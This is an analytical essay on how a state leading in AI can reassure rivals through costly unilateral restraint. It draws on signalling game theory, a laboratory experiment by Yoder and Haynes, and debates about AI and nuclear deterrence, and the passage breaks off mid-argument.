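# Costly unilateral restraint as reassurance from a leading power

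## What problem is unilateral restraint meant to solve?

Unilateral restraint is a state's decision to give up some power it has, or could soon have, before a rival has agreed to do anything in return. Governments do this for many reasons, such as to save money. Another is reassurance, which means convincing a rival that they do not intend to attack or exploit it.

The need for reassurance is clearest when a state leads all others in an important technology and means no harm, but its rival's leaders can't be sure of its intentions. They can see the arsenal or the laboratories and hear friendly speeches, but a government planning an attack would make the same speeches. If they trust it wrongly, they could lose their country, so they prepare for an attack, and those preparations look hostile to the leading state.

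### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, so even peaceful states may arm against each other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic account. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but criminals, but governments rarely have measures like that. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid a coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a fleet, British ministers complained that it could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were half right, but the Germans knew that Britain could threaten their colonies and trade in any quarrel, whatever its intentions.

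He describes the predicament with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, which is the outcome each of them most prefers. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and those who stayed get nothing. No hunter gains by leaving when the others stay, but each will leave if he doubts them enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. A government facing a powerful neighbour often cannot tell which of these two sets of preferences the neighbour has.

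Two of Jervis's further points matter especially for a leading state. First, a country that could survive being cheated can wait and see, while one that could not has to react to early and ambiguous signs. A big lead makes the leader safe in this sense but also lets it exploit everyone else, so weaker states grow apprehensive and arm. Second, no government can bind its successors, so even a rival that fully trusts the present leadership has to wonder about the next one.

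### What the leader has to gain

A rival that expects to fall behind can race to catch up or fight a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. Both responses hurt the leader, so the leader has a selfish reason to reassure its rival.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, states more exactly when reassurance is worthwhile for a leading power. The rival must be unsure of the leader's goals, because a signal would be useless if the rival already knew them, whether friendly or hostile. Those goals must not clash too badly with the rival's, since a state with extreme aims would rather pursue them at once than spend time reassuring others. The rival must also be able to protect itself in some way that leaves the leader worse off. Otherwise, a strong state would do better to look tough and collect concessions.

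In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) appears to deny that a leader in AI faces this problem. He writes that the leading nation has no incentive to join a treaty from which only the lagging one would gain. But he also writes that a lagging state might disrupt the leader's supply chain, sabotage the training of its AI systems or, at the extreme, attack its data centres. A leader exposed to these threats does have something to gain. Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar argument in *Demonstrating Restraint*, in reply to the objection that reassurance is an undue concession. They argue that the United States need only judge that the ability to crush its adversaries is not worth the added risk of war.

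A state with bad intentions also wants to avoid opposition, perhaps more than a state with good intentions does, since its position improves with time. So it has a strong reason to look peaceful.

### Talk, signals and types

A landlord choosing a tenant faces the same problem. Some applicants prefer to pay the rent and look after the flat, while others would rather live there free for three months and vanish. Signalling theory calls the first group benign types and the second hostile types. Between states, a benign type prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, a hostile type prefers to exploit, and only the state itself knows which it is. The landlord begins with a rough idea of how likely an applicant is to be honest. This is prior trust, the probability an observer assigns to the other side being benign before seeing any signal.

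When a prospective tenant says "I am very reliable", that is cheap talk, a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that a hostile type would make as readily as a benign one. Paying a deposit of three months' rent is a costly signal, an act that is informative because a hostile type would be less willing to perform it. An honest tenant expects to get the deposit back, while one who plans to vanish expects to lose it. If honest applicants pay and dishonest ones walk away, the outcome is separating, meaning that the types act differently and reveal themselves. If the deposit is trivial, everybody pays and the landlord learns nothing, which is a pooling outcome. A deposit so large that even honest applicants refuse it also produces pooling.

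Most real signals only partly separate honest people from dishonest ones. Suppose the landlord thinks that half of all applicants are honest, and that nine in ten honest applicants would pay the deposit, compared with three in ten dishonest ones. An applicant who pays then has a three in four chance of being honest, up from one in two, but that may still be too risky for a landlord with only one flat.

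As Yoder stresses, a signal persuades because a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, and an honest sender need not lose anything. States seldom have such a convenient signal, however. The steps that would best show peaceful intent tend to leave even an honest state more vulnerable, so honest states hesitate, which makes them harder to tell from hostile ones. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used a formal model to study how much a state has to risk at a given level of prior trust.

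### What unilateral restraint is not

Deterrence means convincing a rival that an attack would fail or bring punishment, while reassurance means convincing it that it has no need to attack. The two can work together, and threats depend on assurances. As the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out, "stop or I'll shoot" won't stop someone who expects to be shot either way. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AI programme into denial, punishment, and a third group that combines reassurance with reward.

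Reassurance differs from reward. A reward, such as a share of the leader's technology, makes peace more attractive to the rival, and it can do so even if the rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions. Restraint offers the rival less danger, or evidence of less danger, without giving it any goods.

A side that restrains itself unilaterally moves first and risks getting nothing in return, whereas a negotiated treaty makes each side's sacrifice conditional on the other's. In exchange, it can act sooner and doesn't have to agree on terms, which could be very hard for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI overlap so closely that inspectors would have to intrude on both military and economic secrets. Acting alone does not entirely remove this difficulty, because a rival is unlikely to be reassured by a sacrifice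 it cannot see.

Appeasement gives a rival something it has demanded, in the hope that its aims are limited. Reassurance addresses doubts about the leading power's own aims, and doesn't require it to yield on any disputed question. Onlookers may confuse the two. Jervis observed that a retreat that looks normal for a small power can look like weakness in a great one and invite others to take advantage.

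### Not building and not using

A state can show restraint in development, by not building a capability or building it more slowly, or in use, by having the capability but not using it against others.

American nuclear history offers imperfect examples of both restraint in development and restraint in use. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, officials and scientists in Washington argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents held that the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive even a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." President Truman went ahead with the programme. The United States did show restraint in use from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power and did not use the bomb to conquer its rivals. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI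 won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts attribute this restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints. The early stockpile was also small, which makes the episode weaker evidence of good intentions.

For AI, restraint in development could mean declining to build superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at most or all mental work. Restraint in use could mean building the new capabilities but limiting how they are used. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends this to the United States so that other countries do not conclude that the United States means to subjugate them.

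The rival has good reason to care whether the leader goes without a capability or has it and refrains from using it. A capability that does not exist poses no threat under any government until somebody builds it, while an unused one leaves the rival dependent on the good conduct of leaders who have not yet taken office. The leader, however, finds restraint in use more attractive because it preserves its lead.

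### Why the question now arises for AI

Some writers expect AI to give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on rivals and keep that position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to race, thinks a lead of only months could be enough. He calls the resulting military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

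The nuclear claim matters most, since a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate. Pimpale gives one of the more concrete arguments for it. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must find its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, get past its early warning and shoot down whatever survives. He thinks the main obstacle has been cost, more than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 for one side only, that side could stop each missile for a tenth of the missile's price. That example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, whereas Pimpale thinks a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware is possible by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor level with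 the missile. He also expects cheaper engineering to make radar satellites and submarine-tracking underwater drones affordable. OpenAI has sketched a related scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, and the newest American submarines face detection methods decades ahead of what their planners foresaw.

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, does not believe that advanced AI would let an attacker escape nuclear retaliation. The attacker would have to make an enormously complicated operation work the first time, with no realistic rehearsal, against an opponent that could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from outside networks. A state without advanced AI could even smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities beforehand, which Pimpale's satellites and interceptors could not stop. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that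 a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough to inflict vast damage on the United States. Mazarr doubts that any state would gain a sudden lead, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment that offers a chance at supremacy.

The sceptics have the stronger case about a disarming strike, because it would have to be nearly perfect to stop the defender from retaliating with a few surviving warheads. A large AI lead could still do harm, however. Winter-Levy himself told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion.

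Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, so a government convinced that its deterrent is about to fail may act on that belief even if it is wrong. Whether Beijing believes anything like this is a separate question. The first premise in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China would have much less to fear if it stayed close behind. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts see no such moment approaching and regard the competition as gradual. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, though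 they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one.

They are also cautious about predicting preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the other side's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But they note that Washington accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a similar gamble would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Pimpale argues that sabotage works only early, before the leader has trained its strongest systems. A rival that agreed would have to decide whether to act while the evidence was still poor, so the leader would have to reassure it before then.

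## When does giving something up show peaceful intent?

A leading state that wants to reassure its rival needs to take a step that is small enough for a peaceful state to risk but large enough to deter a hostile one from taking it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd used a formal model to argue that such a step exists. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the model in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, and thought it helped to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes assigned numbers to the model and paid people to play it as a game.

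### Kydd's two-round game

Two states meet twice. Each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, for instance by cutting their forces, or to defect by keeping or enlarging them. Neither knows the other's type, and both start with the same prior trust, written t. Yoder and Haynes use these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to a benign state | Payoff to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
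| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A hostile state loses as much as a benign one if it trusts the other side and the other side cheats.

If the states met only once, a benign state would cooperate only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to be benign. This is because cooperating gains it one point against a cooperator (2 instead of 1) and loses it one point against a defector (−1 instead of 0). Two benign states that each give the other a one in three chance of being benign would therefore both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, which is the simplest form of the security dilemma.

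The first round gives the states a chance to learn more about each other. Its payoffs are those in the table multiplied by α, the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second-round stakes. The first round matters a fifth as much as the second if α is 0.2, and twice as much if α is 2. Each state then sees what the other did, revises how much it trusts the other, and plays the second round at full stakes.

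In the game, the first round represents the act of restraint, and α measures how much that act puts at risk compared with the larger decision that follows, such as whether to sign a treaty halving both arsenals. Both states move at once, so the game isn't strictly unilateral. But a state that cooperates in the first round doesn't know whether the other will, which is the same risk a state takes when it restrains itself first.

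### Four ways the game can go

Yoder and Haynes describe four equilibria of this game. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither state could do better by changing only its own conduct.

If the states trust each other fairly well and the first-round stakes are low, hostile and benign states both cooperate in the first round, which is called cooperative pooling. A hostile state cooperates because it gives up little by doing so and keeps the other side unsuspecting until the second round, when there is more to take. A benign state learns nothing from the other side's cooperation but already trusts it enough to cooperate, so if the other side is hostile, it cheats the benign state in the second round.

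When trust and stakes are both low, the equilibrium is mixed. Benign states risk a small first step, and hostile states sometimes copy them. A cooperative move then raises trust without proving peaceful intent, and benign states respond by cooperating some of the time.

When trust is low and the stakes are high, no one risks cooperating in either round. This outcome, called competitive pooling, is the one that pessimists about reassurance describe.

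The fourth possibility is a separating equilibrium, in which benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect. Two benign states then cooperate fully in the second round. This equilibrium exists only when the stakes fall within a middle range, which depends on trust.

In a fifth equilibrium, which exists at every level of trust and stakes, all states defect in both rounds because each expects the others to. Kydd sets it aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, on the grounds that states that trust each other enough would not settle on an outcome that is worse for both. That seems reasonable for two governments that can see how to avoid that outcome, but it is an assumption, so a step of the right size makes reassurance possible without guaranteeing it.

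### How large the step has to be

The limits of the middle range follow from the published payoffs above with a little algebra. They are not quoted from Kydd or from Yoder and Haynes.

Suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round, that hostile ones defect, and that nobody cooperates in the second round with a state that defected in the first. Could a hostile state gain by posing as a benign one? Posing costs it α, whatever the other side does. Against a cooperator it gets α instead of 2α, and against a defector it gets −α instead of 0. In return, it can cheat in the second round, which is worth 2, but only if the other state is benign and so falls for the pose. The probability of that is t, which makes the expected prize 2t. A hostile state therefore refuses to pose when the cost is at least as large as the prize:

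α ≥ 2t

A benign state making the same move pays a different price. With probability 1 − t it meets a defector and loses α, as a hostile state would. With probability t it meets a cooperator, and then it gains α, because it prefers cooperating together (2α) to cheating (α). Its average cost is (1 − t)α − tα, or α(1 − 2t). Its prize is mutual cooperation in the second round, which is also worth 2 and also comes with probability t. So it accepts the risk when

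α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t, which means α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

When t is at least one half, the average cost is zero or less, and no first step is too large for a benign state. When t is below one half, the two types separate if α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t).

The two types stand to gain the same amount and differ only in how much they lose by giving something up. The benign state's loss is smaller than the hostile state's by a share 2t, where t is the level of trust. When trust is one in three, its loss is two thirds smaller, which leaves a wide range of steps that the benign state will take and the hostile state won't. When trust is one in ten, its loss is only a fifth smaller, and the two types behave almost alike.

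| Prior trust (t) | Smallest step a hostile state refuses | Largest step a benign state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | no limit |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | no limit |

These limits agree with the predictions that Yoder and Haynes list for 18 combinations of trust and stakes. At trust of one third, they predict a mixed equilibrium for α of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, all below the lower limit of 0.67, and separation at 0.8 and 1. They class α = 2 as competitive pooling, but it could also be classed as separation because it lies exactly on the upper limit, where a benign state is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At trust of one half, separation begins at α = 1 in their list, and at two thirds the only separating case they tested is α = 2.

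When trust is one third and α = 1, a hostile state would have to give up 1 to cooperate, for an expected gain of 0.67, so it defects and reveals its hostility. A benign state gives up only 0.33 for the same expected gain, so it cooperates. If α were 0.4, the hostile state would give up only 0.4 for that gain and would be tempted to cooperate to appear benign.

At trust of one in ten, the step has to be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 of what comes later. Hostile states would copy a step worth only 0.15, and benign states would refuse one worth 0.30. Kydd is right that a workable step exists, since 2t/(1 − 2t) is larger than 2t however small t gets. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls, and the state must know the level of trust to find it. If trust were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the range would run from 0.30 to 0.43, which doesn't overlap with the first range. A government that misjudged trust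 by five percentage points could therefore pick a step that fails, and no government can measure trust, or the importance of a missile cut, anywhere near that precisely.

A state can't always choose the size of the step, because what it can give up, such as a weapons programme or a base, tends to be indivisible. The same inequalities then give the level of trust the step requires. If the only available step matters as much as the question that follows (α = 1), it separates benign states from hostile ones when trust is between one quarter and one half. Below a quarter, benign states won't take it, and above a half, hostile states will take it too.

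The t in both inequalities is the acting state's estimate of its rival. The state uses this estimate to judge how likely it is to be cheated and, if it is itself hostile, how likely it is to find someone to cheat. Yoder and Haynes assume for simplicity that both sides start with the same estimate, and they report that Kydd's main results hold without this assumption. A leading state's own suspicions therefore limit what it can show. If its leaders are convinced that the rival is an aggressor, they will find almost any step that would reveal their intentions too dangerous, even if they want only to be left alone.

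As trust falls, both limits fall and move closer together. That pattern carries over to real states, but the exact figures do not, because they depend on the payoffs.

### Too cheap or too dangerous

Offensive realists, political scientists who think states can never be confident of each other's intentions and so must prepare for the worst, reject this approach. They believe any conciliatory step is either too safe to be informative or too dangerous to take. Even a peaceful state won't risk cooperating when it is insecure. Once states are secure enough to take that risk, hostile ones will cooperate too, to hide their aims until a better opportunity comes. Offensive realists think the conditions in between, where only peaceful states would cooperate, hardly ever occur.

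Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, starts from the vulnerability that giving something up usually brings. He thinks that defensive realists, who believe that states can reveal their motives by changing their military posture, have not fully accounted for this constraint. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, goes further and argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) responded to him in *Correspondence*, but he has not changed his view. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026), he maintains that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

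In Kydd's model, cooperation is equally dangerous for benign and hostile states, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit the other side, which a benign state never wanted. A benign state is therefore always willing to go a little further than a hostile one, and a step that only a benign state would take shows that the state is benign. In a passage that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd concludes that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

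The argument is logically sound. If peaceful states are more likely than hostile ones to take a given step, a rational observer who sees a state take it must trust that state somewhat more, and cannot keep assuming the worst. Yoder and Haynes even call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states. They also address a possible counterexample, a formal model by Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay meant to support the pessimists. States in that model can only exchange costless messages, so it has no bearing on what they could learn from costly acts.

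The objection still has considerable practical force, though. The margin is thinnest for the rivals with the least trust, who are also the ones that most need reassurance. Even if a theorem shows that a margin exists between 0.20 and 0.25 of some quantity, a defence minister may be unable to use it, because the quantity has not been measured. Misjudging the step can also do harm, since one that is too small can teach the rival to dismiss the next, and one that is too large can expose the state that takes it.

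Kydd's model may be too pessimistic, however, because it treats each state's type as fixed, so restraint can reveal preferences but cannot change them. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) instead lets cooperation gradually change what the other side wants. This gives benign states another reason to cooperate first, and they may keep cooperating even after an unfriendly reply, in the hope of winning the other side over. But two benign states can still end up in conflict, in ways that the standard model leaves out.

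### What to cut

Two cuts of the same size can reveal very different things about a state's intentions, depending on which forces it gives up. Jervis, and later the political scientist Charles Glaser, emphasized the difference between weapons for attacking and weapons for defending. A country can hold a border with mines and fortifications, but it needs mobile forces to cross one.

Giving something up is evidence of peaceful intent when an expansionist state would lose more by it than a state that doesn't want to expand. Suppose a country has both minefields along its own border and an armoured force able to break through its neighbour's. Leaders who want only to keep what they have can spare much of the armour, but leaders planning an invasion need it, though they might well give up the minefields or many of the border guards. A hostile government would find it harder to cut its armour than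 to keep a general promise to cut its armed forces by a tenth, because it could meet the general promise by cutting units it didn't need for its plans. The same logic applies to two other kinds of act that Yoder and Haynes mention, passing up an easy chance to expand and investing in mainly defensive technology.

In the game, choosing the right thing to cut helps a distrusted state more than finely adjusting the size of the cut. Take trust of one in ten again, but suppose that the first step exposes a state to only half the usual loss if the other side cheats, because the state has given up weapons it didn't need for its own defence. The range is then 0.36 to 0.57, about four times as wide as the earlier range of 0.20 to 0.25. If the step also doubles the gain from cheating that a hostile state forgoes, because it can no longer strike at a neighbour that has relaxed its guard, the lower limit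 falls to 0.27.

Montgomery warns against making too much of this. He argues that reassurance is no easier when offensive and defensive weapons are easy to tell apart and defence has the advantage, the conditions scholars usually consider best for it. When defence has the advantage, aggressors also buy defensive weapons, so owning them doesn't show good intentions. And because everyone is safer, a peaceful state has to make large concessions to stand out. The arithmetic above partly supports his argument. Halving the loss raised the smallest useful step from 0.20 to 0.36, because a hostile state with less to fear can make a larger concession to appear peaceful. But in the model, the largest step that a benign state will accept rises even faster, so the range between the two widens. The model, however, leaves out his point about what aggressors buy, and whether a government could persuade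 its own generals to accept a concession of that size.

Montgomery thinks a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. He tests this against the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies. The naval race shows how rarely the distinction between weapons is clear, since any British navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping could also threaten Germany's.

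### What people do when they play the game

The people who receive an informative signal may not treat it as informative. Yoder and Haynes call a signal objectively credible if benign states are more likely to send it, and subjectively credible if it leads observers to trust the sender more. Kydd's mathematics deals with objective credibility. To study subjective credibility, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play Kydd's game in an economics laboratory at Purdue University. The 18 sessions produced 8,046 observations.

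In each round of play, a computer paired the participants at random and told each one whether he or she was benign or hostile. All they knew about their partner was the chance that the partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first-round stakes also varied at random, with α set at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. In the second round, two benign players who cooperated earned a dollar each, and a player who cooperated while the other defected earned nothing.

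Between the rounds, each player saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type, and stated how sure they were, from 50 to 100 per cent. A correct guess earned 50 cents. This let Yoder and Haynes directly observe beliefs that historians can only infer from memoirs and minutes.

The experimenters designed the test to favour Kydd's theory. Under the theory, benign players should cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and in 14 of them two benign players should always cooperate in the second. The experimenters added the two higher levels of trust partly because an early trial using only the lowest level had produced far less cooperation than the theory implied.

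The results went in the direction Kydd would expect. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes (α) were middling, and less often when they were 0.2 or 2. As in his account, this was because the two types behaved most differently at middling stakes. Hostile players quickly stopped cooperating as the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while benign players kept cooperating at about the same rate until the stakes passed 0.6.

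Riskier gestures were also better evidence of peaceful intent. Benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of all cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up about equally often, half of all players were benign, so a gesture at the lowest stakes was barely better than no evidence. Players understood this at least roughly, since their trust in a partner who had cooperated rose more when cooperating had been risky. Benign players were also more willing to cooperate again after both players had cooperated in a riskier first round.

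Cooperation, however, was far less common than the model implies. Across all levels of trust, second-round cooperation among benign pairs peaked at just over 40 per cent, at α = 0.6. With the highest trust, it peaked at 54 per cent, at α = 1. Benign players in the highest-trust condition had a two in three chance of facing another benign player and should have cooperated in the second round even if they had learned nothing from the first, but about half of the benign pairs failed to do so.

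At the lowest level of trust, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs fell into conflict even when α was between 0.4 and 1. In the model, all such pairs cooperate when α is 0.8 or 1. Kydd had argued that initial mistrust need not prevent cooperation if states choose a small enough first step, but in the laboratory it clearly did. Yoder and Haynes point out that this doesn't refute his logic, because in his model the workable range narrows as trust falls, so ordinary human error would be enough to make players miss it more often.

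Some players were also too pessimistic. Benign players defected 43.4 per cent of the time in conditions where they would have done better to cooperate first, given how others actually behaved. With the highest trust and α = 0.6, cooperating in the first round earned 91 cents on average and defecting earned 65. Fear of losing money may explain part of this, but the players' stated beliefs suggest that it is not the only reason. In conditions that favoured cooperating first, benign players who had defected raised their trust by about 19 percentage points after seeing a partner cooperate, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated themselves. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time and the cooperators 79 per cent.

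Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people, not a response the situation forces on everyone. If they are right, whether restraint reassures a rival depends partly on who governs that rival. Worst-case thinkers also make caution more sensible for everyone else, because they may not cooperate even when they are benign. If only 57 per cent of benign players cooperate, a player with a two in three chance of meeting a benign partner has only a 38 per cent chance of meeting one who is benign and will cooperate.

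Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found a similar asymmetry in a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public. Respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. A reassuring move is therefore unlikely to offset an alarming move of the same size, at least with this audience.

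### How far students can stand in for governments

An experiment like this can show whether people respond to incentives as Kydd's theory requires. The players did, and the payoffs were their only reason to do so. Yoder and Haynes argue that this finding should carry over to policymakers, who have more experience with such problems and so should follow the logic at least as well as undergraduates. They also found no meaningful change in players' behaviour over the course of a session, so confusion in the early rounds probably doesn't explain the results.

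The experiment's figure of roughly one success in two under good conditions is not a forecast for governments. An earlier study that Yoder and Haynes cite found that students and military officers make different choices and handle uncertainty differently, although it used written scenarios instead of an abstract game. Yoder and Haynes think that real leaders may come closer to the model than their students did. That is possible, but higher stakes could also move leaders further from it. A student who trusted the wrong partner lost less than a dollar in the second round, while a leader who does so could lose a war. People who turn down a good bet when they could lose only cents may well be more cautious when they could lose cities. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

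The laboratory setting also removed most of what makes reassurance hard in practice. Players knew the exact odds that their partner was benign, saw clearly what the partner had done, and had no history with that person. Governments have to estimate those odds, verify what a rival has done, and contend with their shared history. Players also had only one move before the round that mattered, whereas a state can make many. Charles Osgood's GRIT plan, for example, proposed a series of announced unilateral steps that invite a response. The stakes of the second round were also the same for everyone and known in advance. A rising state cannot offer its rival that certainty, because it may later be tempted by gains that are out of its reach today.

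## Can a state be believed while its power is still growing?

Yoder argues that growing power gives a state a reason to reassure others but also gives them a reason to doubt it.

### Good behaviour under constraint

A weak state usually cooperates with stronger ones whatever it thinks of them, because they could punish it. As it grows, it has less punishment to fear, so its conduct today is a poor guide to its conduct in ten years. A hostile state also has a strong motive to appear friendly while it grows, because seizing something now might provoke the stronger states into stopping its rise, whereas waiting a few more years would let it seize more at less risk.

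American officials had this difficulty with China after the Cold War. By the early 2000s, China had done little to challenge the international order. As Yoder recounts, some observers pointed out that a China that wanted to overturn that order would have behaved the same way, since cooperation kept its economy growing and gave the United States no reason to contain it. The United States hedged and began to compete with China, though these doubts did not lead to war.

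A state's intentions are easier to judge once its power has peaked. It has already shown what it does when few others can stop it, and they will have less to fear from it each year. A country that leads in AI is also powerful and has a long record, but if AI is about to make it far more powerful, that record comes from years when other states could still hurt it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

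A hostile state that does something alarming can also lie about why. Yoder expects it to say that it acted over an issue its rival cares little about, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it claimed it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. The same ambiguity about motives can make a friendly state look hostile. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over several Western Hemisphere issues that mattered far more to Washington than to London. Growing American power settled those disputes in Washington's favour, and the two countries then found that their wider aims were largely compatible.

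### Why threats are easier to believe

States bargaining over a disputed good have the opposite incentive. Suppose two countries claim the same island. They know they disagree, and each wants the other to think it would fight, so each exaggerates how much it wants the island.

A threat of war is more credible when it comes from a state whose power is growing. If a rising state threatens war over an island today, its rival has little reason to expect the threat to fade, because the rising state will be better placed to fight next year. If the rising state doesn't much want the island, it does better to back down, since now is the worst time for it to fight. So if it stands firm, it probably means what it says.

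Bargaining states also have less reason to lie about which issues matter to them, because they want concessions on those issues. Yoder notes that in the 1960s the United States acknowledged it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin easier to believe. A state with hostile aims gains nothing from such frankness when it is trying to reassure a rival.

### Four kinds of cost

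If words prove little, a state can attach a cost to them. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes tying hands, where leaders incur a cost only if they break their word, from sinking costs, where they incur a cost immediately and cannot recover it. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) expands these two kinds to four by classifying costs according to whether the state incurs them now or later and whether the amount depends on what it does afterward. The same four kinds apply to the prospective tenant described earlier.

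| Kind of cost | When it falls due | Does later conduct change it? | A tenant's version | A state's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | A non-refundable application fee | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Installment | Later | No | Monthly fees under a contract with no way out | Maintaining that base |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A fine for leaving without paying the rent | Losing its reputation after breaking a public promise |
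| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A refundable deposit | Building bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it carries out a threat of war |

Most real acts combine several kinds of costly signal. Mobilising an army costs money at once, improves the army's chances in a war, and embarrasses the government if it then backs down. Quek adds that a state can sometimes stop bearing an installment cost. A promise to go without a weapon for ten years has this weakness, because the government that makes it bears only the first part of the cost.

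Quek also tested how convincing people find each kind of cost. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Each saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. A high cost of any kind made the threat more credible, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible.

Those results concern threats, where sunk costs make sense as a signal. A state that badly wants the territory gains more from being taken seriously than a state that is bluffing, so it will accept a larger sunk cost. With reassurance, a hostile state pretending to be peaceful may gain more than an honest one, because both get peace if the rival trusts them, but the hostile state also gets a chance to exploit the rival later.

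### A model of a state on the way to dominance

Patell and Guest model this reversal formally, adapting Fearon's model. A leading state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it alone knows whether it is benign or hostile. It sends a signal of size m, and its rival, after seeing the signal, either starts a preventive war or waits. If the rival waits, the leading state gains its advantage and then either dominates the rival or leaves it alone.

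Each side loses c in a war. A hostile leading state gains V_D from dominating its rival, and the rival loses V_B if it is dominated, which is more than it would lose in a war. The table uses invented numbers, with c = 10, V_D = 50 and V_B = 100, and leaves out any loss from sending the signal.

| What happens | Benign leading state | Hostile leading state | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks early | −10 | −10 | −10 |
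| The rival waits and the leading state leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival waits and the leading state dominates it | 0 | 50 | −100 |

Suppose first that the signal is a sunk cost, m, and that the rival will attack a leading state that doesn't send it. A benign state that sends the signal avoids a war with a cost of c = 10, so it will accept a sunk cost of up to 10. A hostile state avoids the same war and also gets its chance to dominate, which is worth another V_D = 50, so it will accept up to 60. In general, a benign state sends the signal if m ≤ c, and a hostile one does if m ≤ c + V_D.

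A hostile state will accept any sacrifice that a benign one would. Demanding a larger sacrifice makes matters worse, because the benign state will be the first to refuse. Installment costs also fail to distinguish the two, because the state owes them whether or not it exploits its rival.

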